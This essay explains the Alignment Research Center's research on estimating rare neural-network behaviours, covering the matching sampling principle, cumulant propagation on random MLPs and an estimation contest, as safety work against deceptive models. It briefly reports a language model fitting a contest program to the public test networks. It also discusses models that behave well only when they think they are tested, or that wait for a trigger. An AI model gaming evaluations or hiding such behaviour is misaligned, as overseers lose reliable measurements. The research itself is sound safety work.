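Matolcsi's biggest worry was that LPE might not work at all. Suppose someone prompts ChatGPT with ten random words from the dictionary and wants to estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". The text could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and he couldn't see how anyone would add them up. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds there too.

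ARC usually replies that its estimates only have to use the information available to the model, or to the training process when it produced the model, and don't have to be accurate in an absolute sense. It illustrated this with a model that acts catastrophically when its input solves a logic puzzle. The puzzle has many clauses, and a random input satisfies each one with probability 7/8. If the clauses are treated as independent, the chance of satisfying 200 of them is (7/8)^200, or about 1 in 400 billion. If the puzzle was chosen at random, this is the right average over all the possible puzzles, even though calculating the exact probability for one puzzle may be infeasible.

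If training selected the puzzle because it has many solutions, the estimate could be far too low. But training must then have used some information to select it, and ARC hopes its process for building explanations could collect that information too. Likewise, if a deceptive model knows that a particular opportunity is coming, the estimator should take that knowledge into account.

Matolcsi thought it was reasonable not to require more knowledge than the model has. But this standard makes LPE less useful for ordinary accidents, because a model usually doesn't know how often some odd prompt will make it misbehave. After a year at ARC trying to understand what the standard meant, he wrote that he still couldn't explain it. It's unclear, for instance, what training "knows" about the probability that a 100-word answer ends in a death threat.

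The standard has a clearer meaning for a schemer, which may have its own estimate of how likely it is to see its signal to act. But that estimate would be part of the model's reasoning when it plans, and Matolcsi didn't see how calculating probabilities over many inputs would help find it. Getting the model to reveal it is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

ARC has since moved from language models to simpler networks, where researchers can define the problem fully. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculated the average output of networks with random weights without running any inputs through them. The method's advantage over sampling grew as events became rarer, and developers can use its estimates directly in training. Random networks have none of the structure that training creates,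 so this result doesn't show that the approach would work on ChatGPT. It does meet ARC's matching sampling principle, a standard that anyone can check.

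## Matching sampling as the test of an explanation

In 2025, ARC reorganised its research around one measurable aim, which is to estimate a network's average behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computing. ARC now judges an explanation by the estimates it makes possible. Before then, it had no standard for deciding whether an estimate was good enough. Its researchers had proposed rules for estimators and a way of scoring explanations called surprise accounting, but Hilton said in an October 2025 talk that it had always been confusing why an explanation needed any of these formal properties.

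This aim is useful in practice because anyone can compare an estimator's errors and running time with those of sampling, and because ARC's plan to train models against rare failures needs estimates of this kind. Eric Neyman wrote for ARC in November 2025 that its theoretical progress that year was the fastest since 2022.

Most researchers who study the insides of neural networks want people to understand at least part of what they find. ARC expects the structure of large networks to be too complicated for that. Its explanations may be as long as the network and just as unreadable, because only an algorithm has to use them. Hilton conceded that "explanation" may be a poor word for them. In theory an explanation is just a string of bits, and in practice it might be a large matrix broken into simpler parts.

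Google DeepMind's interpretability team also wanted a better measure of progress. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to safety problems on which experiments could measure progress. ARC, by contrast, still wants a complete account of a network but has given up on making it readable to people.

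### The principle and its loophole

The matching sampling principle (MSP) is the conjecture that ARC's aim is always achievable with good advice. It concerns a network with weights θ and architecture M, the layout of its layers and connections. The network takes random bits x and returns a number, M(x). For safety, M would include a catastrophe detector and return 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. M can also include a program that turns random bits into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals.

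Averaging N random runs gives an estimate whose squared error is, on average, the variance of the network's output divided by N. ARC writes N as 1/ε², where ε is a tolerance that shrinks as the computing budget grows. In Neyman's first attempt at the principle, every architecture has one estimator G, and every choice of weights θ has an explanation π that is at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ. For every tolerance ε, G must meet three conditions:

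1. It takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
3. It is mechanistic.

For example, if a network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, its output has a variance of 0.25. If ε is 0.01, G has about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network would take, and its estimate must be within 0.005 of the true average output.

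ARC limits the length of π for two reasons. It hopes to learn π alongside θ, so updating one should take about as long as updating the other. It also thinks an object containing much more structure than its size would be an outrageous coincidence, which the no-coincidence principle rules out.

The statement doesn't have to mention the computing budget. Suppose a larger network runs the original on 100 random inputs and returns the average. One run of the larger network takes as long as 100 runs of the original, and its output has a hundredth of the variance. An estimator that matches one run of the larger network therefore matches 100 runs of the original, provided the same estimator works however many inputs are averaged. The same trick covers more sophisticated kinds of sampling. For example, matching one run of a program that does importance sampling means matching importance sampling.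 Hilton said that the strongest forms of the conjecture would require mechanistic estimates to beat every sampling method.

However, the first version has a loophole. The average output of a network is a single number, so π can contain that number and G can return it without using any of the network's structure.

ARC closed the loophole by giving the network a second input, c, called the context. G must now estimate the average of M(c, x) over random x for a context it learns only after π is fixed. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, must be at most ε² times the average variance. Each context has its own average to estimate. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10^30 possible contexts, and a π with a trillion entries could list the averages for only about one in 10^18 of them. To do well on the rest, π has to describe something about how the network works.

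G doesn't have to be accurate for every c. M could treat c as a computer program and run it on x, and π can't explain that program because π is fixed before anyone chooses c. Accuracy for every c would require G to predict the behaviour of any program without advice, which Neyman thought was too much to ask.

The most general version of the principle lets θ be any computer program that runs for at most a million steps. An estimator for this case would work for every architecture, since any network is equivalent to a program only slightly longer than its weights. Hilton expects to need something this general because a real AI model may write and run its own code. He agreed that this sounded "scarily ambitious".

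### Explaining while training

An explanation helps a developer only if it can be found, so the "train and explain" version of the principle adds two algorithms. The training algorithm, T, takes a random seed, which determines the starting weights and the choice of training data at each step, and produces θ. The explaining algorithm, E, takes the same seed and produces π. The conjecture is that for every T there is an E that takes at most a fixed multiple of T's time and whose explanations let G match sampling, on average over random seeds and contexts.

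Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of training. The earlier version is the special case in which T and E both have unlimited computing power, so T can choose the hardest weights and E can choose the most helpful advice.

If E takes as long as T, training and explaining a network takes twice as long as training it alone. This is an alignment tax of 100%, which Neyman considered small compared with avoiding catastrophe. But the conjecture would also allow E to take ten times as long as T, for a tax of 1,000%, far above the low tax ARC originally insisted on. Running the estimator during training would raise the tax further.

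The guarantee also covers random contexts, but an adversary searching for input distributions that make a model fail doesn't choose at random. One possible fix is to treat the adversary's search as part of T, so that E could observe it too.

### What counts as mechanistic

Suppose a network takes n random bits, and the only explanation available suggests that its average output is zero. The network is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should count those 100 outputs but keep its estimate of zero for the other inputs, because it has no structural reason to treat them as similar. Its answer should therefore be 100/2^n, which is about 0.0001 if n is 20.

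This looks perverse, since anyone who saw 100 ones in a row would expect another. ARC agrees that there must be a reason for them, and believes that if the network always outputs 1, a short explanation of this exists. G may answer 1 only if π contains that explanation. Hilton described sampling as assuming that whatever made one output large also applies elsewhere, without finding out what it is. This assumption is false for a model that behaves well only while it thinks people are testing it, and sampling can't detect that.

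The rule also applies to the parts of a network. Mike Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center in June 2026, gave several examples. An estimator may not assume that the average loss is low because the loss was low on 100 random inputs. It also may not assume that two neurons are correlated in general because they were correlated on 100 samples, even if the samples came from a mechanistic model of an earlier layer. Otherwise, an estimator could do a little analysis of the network and then use sampling for the rest.

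Winer also described being mechanistic as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. A single neuron can't be deceptively aligned, but analysing neurons one at a time wouldn't rule out deception, because deception depends on how they interact. The pieces therefore need to be simple and independent of one another. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* compares this approach to bridge building, where engineers need quantitative physical reasons to expect a particular bridge to survive heat, traffic and storms, and can't rely on the fact that bridges seldom collapse.

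Winer's main example is estimating how many of the numbers up to 2^30, or about a billion, have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. These numbers score +1 and the rest score −1. For example, 12 scores −1 because it has three prime factors (2 × 2 × 3). Among the numbers up to 100, 49 score +1 and 51 score −1, for an average of −0.02.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. The scores add up to 40, so sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can start by presuming that both scores are equally common and that the scores are independent of each other, which gives an estimate of zero. After checking the same 1,000 numbers, it divides 40 by 2^30, the total count of numbers, and gets about 0.00000004. If the presumption is right, this estimate is typically off by about 0.00003, because the true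 average is typically about that far from zero. An estimate from 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.03, a thousand times as much.

Winer warned that such an estimator could do terribly if its presumptions were false. Mathematicians have long known that the two scores are equally common in the long run. The Riemann hypothesis, a theorem since November 2026, is equivalent to the statement that the total score for numbers up to N grows no faster than N raised to any power above 1/2. Coin flips would give about the same growth, so the estimator's answer of zero is very good for large N. This bound doesn't imply that different numbers' scores are uncorrelated, although Winer had written that this would also follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Whether neighbouring numbers' scores are unrelated is a separate question, known as Chowla's conjecture. ARC claims that if this presumption of independence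 were false, there would be a heuristic argument explaining why, and adding it to π would correct the estimate.

Neyman suggested, as a rough guide, that mechanistic estimators avoid random sampling, but acknowledged that this wasn't entirely correct. Winer's estimator can pick its 1,000 numbers at random and still be mechanistic, because randomness only decides which numbers it checks. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods spread their test points evenly instead of choosing them at random, but ARC doesn't consider them mechanistic because they still assume that the points they check represent the rest.

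### From matching to beating

ARC needs estimates much better than those from sampling, but the principle only requires them to be as good. Neyman's argument for closing this gap starts with a circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple estimate of its average output is 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. Sampling can detect this difference with about 10,000 runs. The difference is too large to be an accident, so some structure must explain it.

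Several gates might reuse the same inputs. In that case, π can identify the connections, and G can correct its estimate without running the circuit. Or the output might depend only on the first 10 bits, and the circuit might happen to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π only has to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G can check the 1,024 combinations itself. If there isn't time to check them all, G can check as many as possible and presume that half of the rest give 1.

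The table compares the typical error of the two methods in the 10-bit case, if the 1,024 outputs are like coin flips.

| Computing budget | Sampling | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 runs | 0.158 | 0.016 |
| 512 runs | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 runs | 0.016 | 0 |

The mechanistic estimate has the smallest advantage at 512 runs, when G can check half of the combinations. Neyman expected many networks to have a range of budgets like this, in which the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling, so ARC didn't conjecture that the best mechanistic estimate would always be much better. But an estimator that matches sampling on every network has to use the network's structure, because it can't rely on unseen inputs being similar to the ones it has checked. Neyman expected such an estimator to do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

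This expectation doesn't follow from the accuracy condition, which requires very little when an event is rare. If a failure happens at a rate p, the variance of the output is about p, so an estimator with time for N runs is allowed a squared error of up to p/N. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of p², so it meets the condition whenever p is below 1/N, which is when fewer than one failure is expected in N runs. For example, if the true rate is 1 in 10^18 and the estimator has time for a million runs, it can meet the condition by answering zero, or by answering 1 in 10^12, which is a million times too high.

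An estimator could therefore match sampling on every network and still be useless for the failures that ARC most wants to predict. ARC's hope of predicting them depends on the structure in π. If π shows that a failure requires three independent conditions, G can estimate the rate of each and multiply them, which is far more accurate than matching sampling requires. An estimator good enough to match sampling on common events could plausibly also do this, but only tests on structured networks can establish it.

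### The missing definition

Ordinary sampling meets the first two conditions of the principle, so the conjecture adds something new only because G must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and Hilton said a definition would make its work much easier. He also said very few borderline cases were left, and that ARC could judge most estimators fairly confidently by asking whether they had ever assumed a hidden reason instead of finding it. This is enough to guide a small group of researchers, but Hilton accepted that other people couldn't yet check a case for themselves.

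Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that ARC spent about six months looking for a formal substitute. They added up an estimator's squared errors for budgets of one run, two runs, three runs and so on. For sampling, the total is the variance multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The researchers conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator with a finite total, which would mean beating sampling by a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If so, researchers could search for estimators that meet this standard. AI systems are much better at working towards a purely formal goal like this than towards one that depends on an undefined word.

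The researchers found such estimators for several problems, including estimating the fraction of possible answers that solve a random logic puzzle. Then an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample involving many layers of random functions, and ARC checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The counterexample disproves a closely related form of the conjecture, so the main conjecture is very likely false too. The substitute was also flawed because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often have a finite total without being mechanistic.

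Hilton and colleagues considered this only a small reason to doubt the MSP, since the counterexample doesn't refute it. They were more pessimistic about finding a simple formal substitute for it. The result also means that a mechanistic estimate can't always beat sampling by even a logarithmic factor. Any large advantage on a trained network would have to come from the structure that training creates.

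### Advice that nobody checks

The principle doesn't require G to check that π is true. Neyman's conjecture about reversible circuits demands more, since the verifier has to reject every advice string for 99% of random circuits. An estimator that accepts any π without checking it seems a strange safeguard against deception.

Neyman gave two reasons for accepting advice that G cannot check. First, in the train-and-explain version, a solution guarantees that the estimates are accurate on average over training runs, whether or not G can check any particular π. Second, some true advice cannot be checked quickly. Suppose T tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E can observe this during training but has no short proof of it, so G has to rely on E's advice. Neyman estimated that guarding against such choices would multiply G's running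 time by roughly the number of weights, which is a factor of about a trillion for a network with a trillion weights.

The first reason replaces trust in π with trust in E. It is convincing if someone has proved that E works for the training algorithm being used. If E has only worked well in experiments, developers can check its estimates against sampling for common events but not for rare ones. The guarantee also holds only on average over random seeds, so it doesn't rule out a bad explanation in a particular training run, and a company might train its most powerful model only once.

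Neyman has suggested that the advice π could be a shorter program that quickly rebuilds θ, which G can check by running it. If π can't be compressed any further, G treats it as having no structure left to explain and estimates the network's behaviour from π itself. This would work if every kind of structure that makes an estimator inaccurate also makes the network compressible. Neyman thought it was unclear whether E could find π as quickly as T finds the network.

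None of this matters yet for the cases ARC has solved, such as those in its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026), because they involve no training and so need no advice. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compared networks with random weights to the base case of a proof by induction, a proof that a claim holds at the start and that each step preserves it. The next step is trained networks, which Hilton expects to be much more difficult.

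## Results on networks with random weights

Networks with random weights need no advice π, so the estimator works from the weights alone. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the Alignment Research Center gave two main reasons for studying random problems. These problems are often hard enough to need new methods but easy enough to solve, and every trained network starts out random.

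In each problem, the estimator receives a random instance, such as one set of random weights, and has to do as well as sampling on average over instances.

### Half-spaces

The first problem ARC solved was to estimate the fraction of a ball's surface that lies on the chosen side of every one of several random planes through its centre, in any number of dimensions n. Each plane divides the surface in half. A unit vector v represents each plane, and a point x is on the chosen side if its dot product with v (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) isn't negative. This fraction is also the probability that every neuron in a one-layer ReLU network is active on a random input.

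Each chosen side contains half the points, so for two planes the presumption of independence gives 1/4. The exact fraction is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, where ρ is the dot product of the two vectors. In 100 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.1 or −0.1. If ρ is 0.1, the fraction is 0.26594. With 20 planes there are 190 pairs, as well as interactions among larger groups, and no simple formula gives the fraction.

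ARC's algorithm takes the planes one at a time. Let h₁ be the function that equals 1 on the chosen side of the first plane and 0 on the other, and define h₂, h₃ and so on in the same way.

1. The algorithm starts with the constant function 1.
2. It multiplies this by h₁, then replaces the result with the closest low-degree polynomial, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error.
3. It multiplies that polynomial by h₂ and again replaces the result with the closest low-degree polynomial, and so on through the last plane.
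4. It returns the exact average of the final polynomial.

With two planes and degree-1 polynomials (straight-line functions), the algorithm replaces h₁ with 1/2 + 0.399(v₁·x) if each coordinate of x is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying this by h₂ and averaging gives 1/4 + ρ/(2π). For ρ = 0.1 that is 0.26592, which is wrong only in the fifth decimal place.

The algorithm uses the largest degree d for which n^d is no more than 1/ε², the number of runs that sampling would get. In 100 dimensions, a budget of 10,000 runs allows degree 2 and a million runs allows degree 3. A higher degree needs a larger budget because a polynomial of degree d has on the order of n^d coefficients. Even within this budget, finding the closest polynomial by ordinary regression would be far too slow, since a million coefficients would involve a table of a trillion numbers. ARC avoided this by building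 the polynomials from Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated when the input comes from a bell curve.

### Random products

The half-space problem is to find the average of a product of random functions, and ARC found that several other problems have the same form. The general method alternates between a deduction step, which multiplies in the next function exactly, and a projection step, which simplifies the result before it becomes too complicated to store. The remaining functions are random but come from a known distribution, so the algorithm keeps the part of the running product that they are most likely to affect. ARC could calculate this part efficiently only in problems with a lot of symmetry.

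One such problem is counting the solutions of a random logic puzzle in which each clause involves three variables. Each function in the product is a clause, which equals 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 otherwise. ARC's estimators for half-spaces and logic puzzles match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

The method is further behind sampling on the permanent of a random grid of 0s and 1s. *Competing with sampling* had listed the permanent of a random grid of +1s and −1s as solved. The Alignment Research Center later noted that matching sampling is trivial there because the terms of the sum are all uncorrelated, so the +1/−1 grid is a much weaker test than the 0/1 grid.

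Hilton and colleagues beat sampling by a logarithmic factor on two problems besides random logic puzzles. One is a calculation that multiplies and adds up large arrays of random numbers. The other is computing the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations. This second result is unusual because it holds for any choice of operations, not just random ones. But a chain of linear operations is much simpler than a neural network, which also applies a nonlinear function at every layer.

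### Sending a distribution through a network

In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results for each neuron, and applies an activation function such as ReLU. ARC tries to estimate the average output of a particular MLP with random weights when its inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

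Cumulant propagation extends covariance propagation to higher orders. It has four steps:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. It calculates the cumulants of each layer's weighted sums using an exact rule.
3. It approximates the activation function with a polynomial and uses this to estimate the cumulants of the neurons' outputs, up to some maximum order K.
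4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then returns the first cumulant of the output, which is the mean.

A small ReLU layer shows what the second order adds. Its two neurons receive x₁ and 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the layer's inputs. Both values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After ReLU, each output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, and the covariance between the outputs is 0.180.

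Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives the first output minus the second and also applies ReLU. The difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322. If the difference followed a bell curve, its average after ReLU would be 0.399 × √0.322, or about 0.23, but the true average is 0.18. Also ignoring the covariance would give a variance of 0.682 and an estimate of 0.33.

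Tracking the covariance removes about two-thirds of the error. The rest comes from treating the difference as a bell curve, even though the difference is exactly zero whenever both neurons are off, which happens about 35% of the time. Cumulants of third and higher order measure such departures from a bell curve. In a wide random network the departure is much smaller, because each neuron sums hundreds of weakly related terms, and such a sum is close to a bell curve.

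Width determines how many orders are worth keeping. In an MLP of width n, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error proportional to 1/n^K. Sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so tracking up to order K is roughly as accurate as sampling with n^K runs. ARC keeps orders up to the largest K for which n^K is below the number of runs in the budget. At width 256, n² is 65,536 and n³ is about 16.8 million, so with a budget of about 70,000 runs the algorithm keeps orders one and two. It then tracks 256 averages and about 33,000 variances and covariances per layer.

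The simple version of the algorithm doesn't achieve this accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that the polynomial approximation works well for two different neurons because their covariance is typically around 1/√n, which makes each further term much smaller than the last. For a neuron paired with itself, the terms don't shrink as the network gets wider. So the algorithm handles cumulants that repeat a neuron separately, and calculates variances exactly when K is 2. When K is odd, it also tracks one number that summarises the next order, such as the sum of the variances when K is 1. Without these two changes, the error stopped shrinking with width. Hilton wrote that ARC found such details only because it had made beating sampling its goal.

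### What ARC proved and measured

Wu and colleagues proved that a refined version of the algorithm can reach a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so it is slower by a factor of the width, ignoring constants. The refined algorithm uses a pattern in the higher-order cumulants to compress them. At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has 16.8 million entries, but the compressed form needs only some multiple of 65,536.

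The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The width grows without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, so the theorem guarantees nothing at any particular width.
- The weights are independent draws from a bell curve, and the error is an average over those draws.
- The target error is small. ε² has to shrink at least as fast as 1/n², though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.
- The activation functions are polynomials, which ReLU isn't. Wu and colleagues believe that the proof would extend to general activation functions with more work.

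They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion runs per network to measure the true averages. With two hidden layers at width 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, the advantage fell to around 10 to 100 times, and with eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

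These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's code often took longer to run than sampling did, because the researchers hadn't seriously tried to make it fast.

The advantage falls with depth because each layer adds to the error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. Ignoring the constant, a third-order estimate for a network with four layers of width 256 would be about as accurate as 262,000 runs. With 32 layers, it would match only about 500 runs.

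For rare events, the last ReLU was replaced with a threshold that outputs 1 if a neuron's input is above 3. Sampling had a budget of 5,695 runs, which makes it worse than guessing zero for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. With a similar budget, the third-order algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000, and it remained better than the other methods until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times lower. This is the clearest evidence so far for ARC's hope that a method that competes with sampling on ordinary averages will do far better on rare events.

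Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16. They adjusted the student's weights to lower the estimated difference between the two networks. The training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The student stopped being a random network as soon as training began, and the algorithm has good guarantees only for random networks.

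### An open contest

ARC thought other people could improve on these algorithms, so in May 2026 it started a contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates each neuron's average output on normally distributed inputs. The score is the squared error of the estimates for the last layer, multiplied by the share of the computing budget that the program uses. The multiplier has a minimum, so a program can't win by making inaccurate estimates with very little computation. Contestants may use any method, including sampling.

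| Round | Width | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from May 2026 | 256 | 8 | 68 billion | None |
| Phase 1, from June 2026 | 256 | 32 | 272 billion | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, closed October 2026 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 trillion | $100,000 |

Each budget allows about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The prizes for Phase 1 included $10,000 for the best algorithmic contribution, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). ARC judges that prize itself and, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, prefers mechanistic methods to those that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants.

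The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledged that the center's methods break down as networks get deeper, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. In Phase 1, which used the deepest networks, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the methods that entrants had published when the round closed. The table compares some of the public scores with that of plain sampling. Lower scores are better.

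| Entry | Method | Score | Compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ednacob | Unpublished | 0.18 × 10⁻⁷ | 35 times better |
| Team Puffi, first entry | Evenly spread directions with a mechanistic correction | 0.91 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 times better |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread directions | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 times better |
| Plain sampling | Random inputs | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Team Puffi, second entry | Mechanistic | 16.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 times worse |

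Two entries that had scored far better than any published method could explain disappeared from the public ranking when AIcrowd recalculated the scores, which left ednacob in first place. Another contestant reported that a high-ranking entry of their own relied on a bug in how the contest counted operations. Prizes depend on a further test with networks that no contestant has seen.

### What the contestants found

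The most successful published idea relies on the fact that doubling the input to a ReLU network of this kind doubles its output, so only the direction of the input needs sampling. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, ran the network on a fixed set of directions from a mathematical object called a Kerdock set. The complete version has 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions, or 66,048 directions counting the opposite of each. Any two directions from different groups are about as far from parallel as possible, at roughly 86 or 94 degrees.

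At least four teams built the complete version. According to jamesrahenry's survey, a contestant called kaileh57 proved that it is nearly optimal. In an idealised model of an infinitely wide network with 32 layers, no other fixed set of the same number of directions can reduce the error further by more than about 0.02%, provided no direction has a negative weight.

This is progress on the contest's problem but not on ARC's, because ARC doesn't count quasi-Monte Carlo methods as mechanistic. The Kerdock set would miss a trigger that isn't in any of its 66,048 directions.

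*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes the team's second entry, which bears more directly on ARC's methods because it starts from ARC's third-order algorithm. At width 256, a full table of fourth-order cumulants would have about 4.3 billion entries, but the team's method estimates the fourth order at each layer from at most four patterns. On 30 test networks, its error at the last layer was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method. It was also 48% lower than that of the fourth-order method, which needed about 200 times as much computation. ARC could use this idea, though the method also depends on constants that the team fitted to other random networks, and its error was about eight times that of the Kerdock set.

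A contestant called trim_qewas measured how well such methods could score if they were given information that a real program wouldn't have. With the exact averages and covariances at every layer, a second-order method would have scored 0.55 × 10⁻⁷, about three times worse than ednacob. Adding the exact third and fourth cumulants of each neuron improved this to 0.08 × 10⁻⁷, which is better than the score of the entry now in first place. The survey's conclusion that methods of this family can't reach the top of the ranking rests on a comparison with scores that AIcrowd has since removed. It is unknown whether any program can estimate the third and fourth cumulants accurately enough within the budget.

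Mechanistic estimates were also useful when combined with sampling. Team Puffi's first entry estimated the averages at layer 9 mechanistically, compared them with the sampled averages at that layer, and used the difference to correct the final answer. This lowered the error by about 18% on average and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

Jamesrahenry also compared a simple mechanistic method with plain sampling at different widths and depths. At width 64, sampling was already ahead at 24 layers, while at width 1,024 the mechanistic method stayed competitive to around 48 layers or more. The two were about equal at the size used in Phase 1, and in a later essay jamesrahenry wondered whether the organisers had deliberately chosen that size for this reason.

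The organisers then moved the contest away from that boundary by making the networks wider and shallower. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the change was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Under the conjectured error formula, ignoring its constant, a third-order estimate at this size would be as accurate as about 262,000 runs, or four times the budget. Phase 2 closed on 17 October, but the organisers don't appear to have published its final results by early December.

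ARC also ran the contest to learn how much language models could contribute to research with a clear numerical goal. Nearly every late write-up from Phase 1 reported that AI agents had run most of the experiments under human direction. One participant, who submitted an 82-page report, said they never edited a line of code in their editor. For another team, GPT 5.5 fitted its program to the public test networks, and the team noticed only when a second model checked the code. AI systems can therefore do much of this work, but only if the score measures what the researchers want.

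### From random weights to trained ones

By themselves, these results provide little evidence about trained networks. Cumulant propagation works because a random network's internal values nearly follow a bell curve, and low-order cumulants capture the small departures from it. Training can make particular high-order interactions important, and an algorithm that drops every high-order cumulant will miss them. ARC's tests also use inputs drawn from a distribution with a known formula, while researchers can describe the text a language model processes only through examples. A random network has no goals to hide, so estimating its average output doesn't test whether the method would detect deception.

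ARC still counts the results as evidence, because the matching sampling principle could have failed on random networks. If nobody could find a mechanistic method that matched sampling on networks with no hidden structure, there would be little reason to expect one for networks with hidden structure.

The success is still incomplete. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as random networks become very deep, or when the width stays fixed and the required error keeps shrinking. Phase 1 of the contest doesn't refute the principle, because the principle allows a mechanistic estimator to be slower by a constant factor and the contest tested only methods people found within a few months. But sampling's lead in the contest shows that ARC hasn't finished what Hilton called the base case.

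One idea for using these methods on trained networks builds on Neyman's suggestion that the advice π could be a compressed version of the weights. The advice would describe a structured distribution from which the weights could have been randomly drawn. Hilton thinks the compression idea doesn't work quite as ARC first stated it. For example, a network might first scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse. The useful structure might then be in the scrambled values, and a description of the original weights might not reveal it.

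Random recurrent networks would be a harder test of the same idea. They use the same weights at every step, and with suitable weights they can carry out any computation, so interesting structure is much more likely to arise in them by chance than in a random MLP. Neyman thought a mechanistic estimator for them might be major progress towards the full principle.

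## Trained networks and facts learned from data

ARC's estimator for random networks tracks only low-order cumulants, but training can make particular high-order ones important. Hilton suspects that the estimator could still work if the advice π specified which high-order cumulants to track.

Suppose ten of a layer's 1,000 neurons each output +1 or −1 at random, and an eleventh always outputs the product of the ten. Any ten of these eleven neurons are independent, so every cumulant of two to ten different neurons in the group is zero, and only the eleventh-order cumulant reflects the connection. The layer has about 2 × 10^25 groups of eleven neurons, far too many to check, but eleven numbers in the advice could identify the right one.

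ARC also needs an algorithm that updates π after each small training step, and it doesn't have one yet. AIcrowd's page for the contest on random networks, *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

### Training only the last layer

ARC's first serious work on training used a network with one very wide hidden layer and a single output. The weights leading into the hidden layer are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the weights that combine the hidden neurons into one sum, which then goes through a final activation function. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC aimed for an estimator that matches sampling for every choice of the trained weights, on average over the random ones. It also wanted an algorithm that builds the advice from a full record of training, in time proportional to the length of that record.

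Cumulant propagation doesn't work here. If the last layer's weights were random, the sum of thousands of weakly related neurons would be close to a bell curve. But training can choose weights that make the neurons' small departures from a bell curve add up in the same direction.

For example, training might make the sum equal to (x² − 1)/√2, where x is one of the inputs and comes from a standard bell curve. The sum then has mean 0 and variance 1. Its third, fourth and fifth cumulants are about 2.8, 12 and 68, while a bell curve's are all zero. If the final activation function is ReLU, an estimator that keeps only the first two cumulants estimates the average output as 0.399, but the true value is 0.342. Keeping a few more orders doesn't guarantee a good estimate, because the cumulants it drops are larger than the ones it keeps.

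ARC's alternative is to describe the function the network computes. This function is close to a polynomial in the inputs, and its coefficients can be stored in tables with one entry for each input, each pair of inputs, each triple and so on. The advice π consists of these tables, which ARC named after the Hebrew letter shin (ש). With 100 inputs, the tables up to degree 3 hold about a million numbers. The advice is allowed to be about as long as the list of trained weights, so these tables fit if the hidden layer has a million neurons. ARC believes an algorithm could learn the tables while the network trains.

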